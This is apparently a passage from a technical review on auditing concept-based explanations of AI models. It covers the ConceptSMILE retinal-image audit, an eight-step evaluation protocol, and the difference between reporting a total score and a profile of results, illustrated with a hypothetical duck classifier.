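Poeta and colleagues found that only 9 of the 40 methods introduced a new metric, so new metrics only partly explain why evaluations remain separate. The choice among existing metrics may matter more, since researchers have good reason to report the ones on which their method does well. FACE and GCAV, for instance, each did well on a quantity it optimises.

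Research communities also form around different kinds of model. Researchers who train models on concept labels can measure concept accuracy directly, while those whose models learn concepts without labels have no labels to compare against. Nauta and Seifert observe that most evaluation methods were designed for explanations of already trained models, especially heatmaps. Researchers often treat faithfulness as guaranteed for models with built-in explanations.

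Some of this specialisation is sensible, because different models fail in different ways. The weights of a CBM's final layer are known exactly, but its concept scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. When concepts are extracted from a trained network, both their names and their importances may be wrong. Specialisation still leaves gaps. Sinha and Zhang use six criteria, including leakage, robustness and response to corrections, to compare ten models that learn from concept labels. The best model meets four of the six. The criteria may still be compatible, since most of the models were designed to fix only one or two problems.

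Evaluations often stop at one or two properties, probably more because of habit and incentives than cost. Concept labels and human studies are expensive, but completeness, deletion tests and stability require neither, so researchers with access to a model and its class labels could report all three today. Poeta and colleagues therefore call for standardised evaluation protocols.

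## What a unified audit would test

ConceptSMILE, an audit by Mollapour and colleagues, is a step towards such a protocol. It applies five measures to the same concept scores. They tested it on retinal photographs, using three concepts that matter to an eye doctor: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two existing systems produced the scores. MedSAM, a medical image-segmentation model, outlines each structure and assigns it a confidence score. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answers a fixed prompt about all three.

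### How ConceptSMILE works

The auditor records the concept scores for the original photograph, divides the photograph into about seven regions, and makes 50 copies with different combinations of regions blacked out. The same system then scores every copy, which gives a shift for each concept:

Δₖ = score for the original − score for copy k

Copies that still resemble the original count for more. An image network called DINOv2 turns both pictures into vectors, and copy k gets the weight

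wₖ = exp(−dₖ²/σ²)

where dₖ is the distance between the two vectors and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. The researchers compared two distances, cosine and Wasserstein. The results below use cosine unless stated otherwise.

Boosted decision trees then learn to predict the shift from the list of blacked-out regions. They are a surrogate for the concept score, whereas the surrogates in SURF and similar measures predict the model's final output. The auditor can now calculate five measures.

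| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Attribution accuracy | the regions the surrogate treats as important, and reference labels for the relevant regions |
| Fidelity | the surrogate's predicted shifts, and the actual shifts |
| Faithfulness | how much of the concept's evidence a copy hides, and the size of the shift |
| Stability | the explanation before and after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the picture |
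| Consistency | the importance scores from repeated runs on the same picture |

The study used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public collections (HRF, APTOS, ODIR5K and IDRiD), and made 50 masked copies of each, for 2,000 in total. Seven regions allow only 127 combinations with at least one region visible, so 50 copies cover about 40% of them. However, each region takes up about a seventh of the picture on average, while a lesion can be tiny, so blacking out a lesion usually removes much else.

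### Results that disagree

Neither system did better on every measure. With the Wasserstein distance, the surrogate predicted MedSAM's shifts better than the vision-language model's, with an average R² of 0.85 against 0.51 (R² is the share of variation the surrogate accounts for). But the vision-language model's vessel concept was the only concept with a statistically significant faithfulness correlation in all four collections. Only seven of the 24 correlations were significant.

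The measures can also contradict each other about a single concept. For MedSAM's lesion concept on HRF, attribution accuracy had an AUROC of 0.22, which means that regions without a lesion usually got more importance than regions with one. Yet the faithfulness correlation was 0.62, among the highest for MedSAM. This could happen if the faithfulness measure used MedSAM's own outline to locate the lesion. If the outline was wrong, blacking out the area inside it would still lower MedSAM's lesion score and produce a high correlation, while independent labels would reveal the mistake. Mollapour and colleagues don't specify how they located the evidence, so this is a guess.

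On ODIR5K, the vision-language model's vessel concept had a faithfulness correlation of 0.59 and a stability score of 1.00 for both the date and the logo, but the surrogate's R² was only 0.06. That correlation means the amount of vessel hidden accounts for about 35% of the variation in the size of the shifts. The surrogate had the exact list of hidden regions but explained only 6% of the variation it had to predict. One possible reason is that the surrogate has to predict the direction of a shift, which the correlation ignores, and masking may have raised the score in some copies and lowered it in others. Fifty copies may also be too few to train the trees. Either way, an explanation based on this surrogate would be almost uninformative despite its perfect stability.

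For the same concept, the paper's fidelity table lists an R² of 0.51 with the Wasserstein distance and a weighted R² of 0.05. The 0.51 may have a misplaced decimal point, because the same pair reappears as 0.05 and 0.05 in the attribution accuracy table, where it doesn't belong. In that table, the accuracy and F1 columns for the vision-language model on HRF and APTOS repeat R² and weighted R² values from the fidelity table almost digit for digit, so those attribution results are unusable.

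Two design choices also make the scores look better than they are. The researchers chose the boosted trees because they had the best fidelity on these photographs, then reported that fidelity as a result. Their stability index is the intersection over union of the regions in two explanations, but they don't report the overlap expected by chance, which is high when there are few regions. For example, if each explanation listed five of seven regions, any two would share at least three, and the index could not fall below 0.43.

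### What ConceptSMILE leaves out

The audit by Mollapour and colleagues omits completeness and human interpretability, although they criticize measuring such properties separately. It doesn't measure leakage, and no clinicians took part. No further model uses the concept scores from MedSAM and Qwen2.5-VL, so there is no diagnosis to explain, and the audit can't test whether an output depends on the scores. Its faithfulness test is closer to a test of grounding, since it measures how a concept score responds to evidence in the image.

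The masks may be too coarse even to test grounding. A duck's webbed feet and the water around them would often fall in the same region. Blacking out that region could lower a "webbed feet" score that responds only to water, and the concept would wrongly pass the test.

Still, the basic procedure works with any system that produces concept scores, including one whose internals the auditor cannot see. Because their results conflicted, the researchers sensibly conclude that auditors should judge each concept on several measures rather than a single total.

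### An ordered protocol

The proposed protocol below combines tests from separate papers into one audit, which is itself untested. The order of the tests matters because some results are meaningless unless an earlier test has succeeded.

| Step | Data | Control | Pass condition | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | the model, inputs, concepts and intended user | a rival claim, such as a different name for the concept | some possible result would contradict the claim | there is nothing definite to test |
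| 2. Validate the metrics | planted features and explanations of known quality | a perfect explanation and random concepts | perfect scores best and random worst, by more than the noise | the metric is unfit, and the explanation remains unjudged |
| 3. Accuracy and grounding | labels for each input and the location of the evidence | masks of equal size over unrelated parts and random areas | scores match the labels and respond mainly to the named evidence | the name is wrong, or the score also uses something else |
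| 4. Completeness and leakage | outputs, concept scores and true concept labels | random scores, and a classifier that sees only the true concepts | scores recover the output and add little beyond the named concepts | concepts are missing, or scores contain unnamed information |
| 5. Faithfulness | scores, importances and the model's outputs | removal of equally many random concepts | top concepts matter more than random ones, and a simple surrogate matches all outputs | the explanation describes the computation wrongly |
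| 6. Causal effect | pairs of inputs that differ in one concept | pairs that differ in an irrelevant detail | the stated effect matches the measured one | the concept only goes along with the real cause |
| 7. Robustness | irrelevant changes, new seeds and new example images | relevant changes that should alter the score | scores stay put under irrelevant changes and move under relevant ones | the explanation depends on accidents, or the model does |
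| 8. Human use | people doing the intended task, with cases the model gets wrong | people who see only the model's answer | people predict the model or decide better than the control group | the explanation doesn't help, even if it is correct |

### Before judging the explanation

A claim precise enough to test might be "In photographs of ducks and sparrows like these 100, the score is high because webbed feet are visible, and a lower score would make 'duck' less likely." The claim is limited to photographs like these because it could hold for them and fail for birds filmed at night.

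Before seeing any results, the auditor should also write down which property each metric is meant to measure and the minimum acceptable score. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys of explanation methods and finds that researchers often introduce metrics without declaring the property they target and report results without saying where they are valid, and that they rarely interpret disagreements between metrics. An auditor who sets the minimum after seeing the results can choose one that the explanation already meets.

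The audit should next check that its metrics distinguish good explanations from meaningless ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared metrics on trained SAEs and two baselines, an untrained SAE and random activations, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Only the paper's own two matching scores and a metric called TAPAScore clearly separated the trained SAEs from both baselines.

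Passing such a check isn't enough if the auditor wants to compare two serious candidates. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, each training seed produced a different winner on several benchmark scores, including one-feature sparse probing. Before step 3, the auditor therefore needs to know how noisy the metric is and, if the audit compares methods, how much the scores vary with retraining.

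### Testing the scores

The audit would test accuracy before grounding because the accuracy test takes less work and can quickly rule out a bad score, provided the labels describe the individual photograph. A score with high accuracy still needs the masking test, with masks of the same size. Water covers far more of a photograph than a duck's feet do, so with unequal masks the score could seem to depend on water only because the water mask hides more of the picture.

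For completeness in built-in concept models, Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting the bypass gap:

bypass gap = model's accuracy − accuracy of a classifier trained on the concept scores alone

The gap is large if the model uses information that never appears in the scores. It was 7.2 percentage points for a CEM trained on class-level labels and 15.3 for one trained on per-image labels. For standard CBMs, it was 3.6 and 1.0 points, respectively. A standard CBM is a useful control because its gap should be zero by design, so the 3.6 points probably reflect differences in how the two classifiers were trained. The researchers warn that the gaps of the two models aren't directly comparable, but training differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 15.3 points. The 7.2-point gap is less conclusive. With class-level labels, a classifier that used the CEM's internal vectors reached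 75.0%, against 69.7% from the scores, which is further evidence that the scores leave out information the model uses.

One test for leakage rounds every score to yes or no and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses, but it can miss information that survives rounding, such as a species' typical pattern of attributes. With per-image labels, the CEM's classifier lost 13.5 points and the CBM's lost 5.1. With class-level labels, neither lost more than 0.6, though the scores may still contain unnamed information.

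Leakage tests also have to distinguish what a representation contains from what the model can use. In *Measuring What Matters*, a CEM classified robots whose type of foot had not appeared in training. A classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for these robots could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. When the classifier was trained on robots with familiar feet, its accuracy on the new ones was between 30% and 90%. The vectors contained the information, but a model trained on the familiar feet could not reliably extract it. An auditor who wants to know what the final layer uses should therefore train the classifier on the same inputs the final layer learned from and test it on the new ones.

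### Testing the output

Removing random concepts is an essential control in step 5, as results from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) illustrate.

| Concepts kept or removed | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Only the top 3 kept | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Only 3 random concepts kept | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| Top 3 removed | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| 3 random concepts removed | 47.8% | 27.2% |

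Removing the top three concepts lowered accuracy by 69 points on both ImageNet and CUB. Removing three random concepts lowered it by 34 points on ImageNet and 49 on CUB, so the choice of concepts accounts for about half of the drop on ImageNet and less than a third on CUB. Without this random control, the two results would look equally good.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) use the same control for language models that classify emotions and toxic comments. They remove the concepts that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random concepts. They point out that a difference shows that the model relies on the chosen concepts, but not that each one has a clean meaning or that together they account for the whole prediction. They therefore check each concept's name separately, against the phrases that activate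 it.

These internal tests should come before the edits to the input in step 6 because they take less work and can narrow down which concepts to edit. There is little reason to produce realistic pictures of birds with different feet if changing the "feet" score never changes the output. The edits also need a control, such as repainting a branch in the background. If that changes the output as much as replacing the feet does, the editing itself is probably the cause.

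An auditor who also tests human corrections should include a run with the model's own rounded concept predictions, to separate the effect of losing leaked information from the effect of the concept.

### Stability and use

A score that is always 0.5 passes every stability test, so step 7 also needs changes that should move the score. ConceptSMILE's lesion results for the vision-language model on APTOS come close to this case. The explanation was almost unaffected by an added date (0.98) and unaffected by a logo (1.00), but the correlation between hidden lesion evidence and the shift in the score was only 0.22, not significantly different from zero. The score may be stable mainly because it responds weakly to lesions.

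Human tests come last because people can approve of a wrong name. *ConEx* (2026) has a useful design for testing whether people recognise a concept. Participants see a picture with one concept highlighted and choose the match from five candidate concepts from the same class, so guessing is right 20% of the time. They also mark which candidates they recognise and describe each in one or two words. The researchers convert these descriptions into word vectors and measure their similarity.

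Agreement among participants doesn't show that they have identified what the score depends on. The examples could expose the duck model's wrong name only if they included the sparrows on water, which score high, and the ducks away from water, which score low.

### The duck model's results

The duck model would get the following scores on ten tests, each scaled so that 1 is best.

| Test | Score | Reason |
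|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 0.95 | the score matches the label in 95 of 100 photographs |
| Completeness | 1 | the score alone predicts the species as well as the model does |
| Absence of leakage | 1 | the score adds nothing about the species beyond what the true label for feet reveals |
| Surrogate match | 1 | a rule based on the score reproduces all 100 outputs |
| Score deletion | 1 | setting the score to 0 changes all 51 "duck" outputs |
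| Correction | 1 | with the true concept values, all 100 outputs are right |
| Repeatability | 1 | a second run gives the same scores |
| Naming | 0.94 | 48 of the 51 photographs that score 1 show webbed feet |
| Foot masking | 0 | painting over the feet changes no score |
| Background swap | 0 | exchanging land and water changes every score |

The mean is 7.89/10, or 0.79, although the model never uses the concept in its explanation. An explanation that scored 0.75 on every test would rank lower, even though its score would respond somewhat to the feet.

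Whoever chooses the tests can also change the mean without falsifying any result. Dropping foot masking and the background swap would raise it from 0.79 to 0.99. Keeping them and adding five more tests that start from the score, all of which the model would pass, would raise it to 0.86.

### One total or a profile

Economists have long argued about the same problem in indices that rank countries. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) distinguish components that can compensate for one another from those that can't. For example, a high national income per person should not make up for a low life expectancy. The OECD's *Composite indicators of country performance* notes that governments value these indices because they make large amounts of information easy to understand, but that they can mislead and are easy to manipulate.

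There is a good case for combining the scores into a total, because a hospital can't use a list of ten scores to choose between two explanation methods without weighing them somehow. If one method is more stable and the other more complete, a published formula at least makes the weights visible. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) takes this approach for explanations based on feature importance, merging the results of several explanation methods with a weighted ranking that balances several quality metrics.

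But ranks hide the size of a difference and whether even the best method is any good. Kumar and Ahuja found that the most faithful of seven concept methods still put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. A ranking would place that method first, while a limit of, say, a tenth would reject all seven and show a buyer that none is good enough.

A geometric mean can still hide a serious fault. It would reject the duck model, because it multiplies the scores and a single 0 makes the total 0. But if the two zeros were 0.1 instead, the geometric mean would be 0.62, a score that a mediocre explanation with no particular fault could also get.

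A profile with minimum requirements fits the purpose better. It lists each result, and an explanation fails if it falls short on any property the claim needs. For the duck model, the profile would show that the output depends on the score, but that the score doesn't depend on webbed feet. If the analyst renames the concept "water", concept accuracy and naming rise to 1, and the score should no longer be expected to depend on the feet. It should now change when the background is swapped, and it does. The corrected explanation would be sound, and it would show users that the classifier can't recognise ducks away from water.

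Totals can still help users choose among explanations that meet every minimum, since users might reasonably trade off the remaining differences, such as accepting slightly lower completeness for a shorter list of concepts. Good readability should never compensate for a score that measures the wrong thing.

When an audit sets minimum scores, an explanation just above a minimum passes and one just below it fails, even if the difference is noise. To reduce this problem, the auditor can require the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum. The duck model's accuracy of 95% on 100 photographs has a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%, so it would not meet a minimum of 90% under this rule. Averaging several metrics of the same property doesn't solve the problem, because some may be mostly noise, as two faithfulness metrics seemed to be in *DocXEval*.

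### Cost

Calculating a metric often takes fewer resources than running models repeatedly, labelling concepts and recruiting people. After the concept scores are extracted, SURF's surrogate needs about 200 arithmetic operations per photograph in Kumar and Ahuja's test, compared with 205 million for ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate.

ConceptSMILE needs 51 sets of concept scores per photograph, one for the original and 50 for its copies. Auditing two systems on 40 photographs would therefore take 4,080 sets, not counting repeated runs or added logos. Mollapour and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini but excluded it because the many altered retinal images seemed to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions. An audit of commercial models may therefore require the provider's permission as well as money.

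Random baselines for SAEs take much more compute, because each one has to be trained. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours per SAE on a single high-end GPU. Training one ordinary SAE and its three random counterparts from three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours for one layer and one level of sparsity.

Human judgements add up as well. Karadag and colleagues needed 2,700 to compare only three CBMs, and those measured preference, not usefulness.

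Running the tests in a suitable order can save much of this work. Suppose an auditor paints over the feet in 20 randomly chosen duck photographs and the "webbed feet" score never changes. If the score responded to feet in at least 14% of such photographs, the auditor would see no change in all 20 less than 5% of the time. This result is enough to reject the name "webbed feet" before anyone recruits participants or generates edited images of birds. The auditor can stop there if the only question is whether to accept the explanation. A developer who wants to repair the model should continue, because the later tests show whether the fault affects the output.

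### Partial audits

Few projects will be able to run all eight steps, but a partial audit can support a narrower claim.

| What the auditor lacks | Tests that remain | Claim without support |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | completeness, score deletion, surrogate match, repeatability | the concept's name is right |
| Access to the model's internals | accuracy, masking, edited inputs, stability, human use | the explanation describes how the model computes its output |
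| Realistic edited inputs | accuracy, leakage, score deletion, repeatability | changing the concept in the input would change the output |
| Participants | all automatic tests | people can understand or use the explanation |

The type of model also determines which tests are worth running. *Measuring What Matters* describes typed decision models, in which a language model answers fixed questions and a known rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. These are CBMs whose concepts are the questions. The rule already shows how the answers lead to the decision, so an auditor doesn't need to fit a surrogate. It makes more sense to test whether each answer is correct and depends on the right evidence.

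For concepts extracted from an ordinary network, even a small audit should include a grounding test for the concept names and a faithfulness test for the importance scores. Ten more runs to check repeatability would take less work, but they would test neither the names nor the scores.

Reports of partial audits should mark every missing test as "not tested" instead of leaving it out. A reader who saw only the first eight rows of the duck model's results would see no result below 0.94 and would not know that two tests were missing, both of which the model fails.
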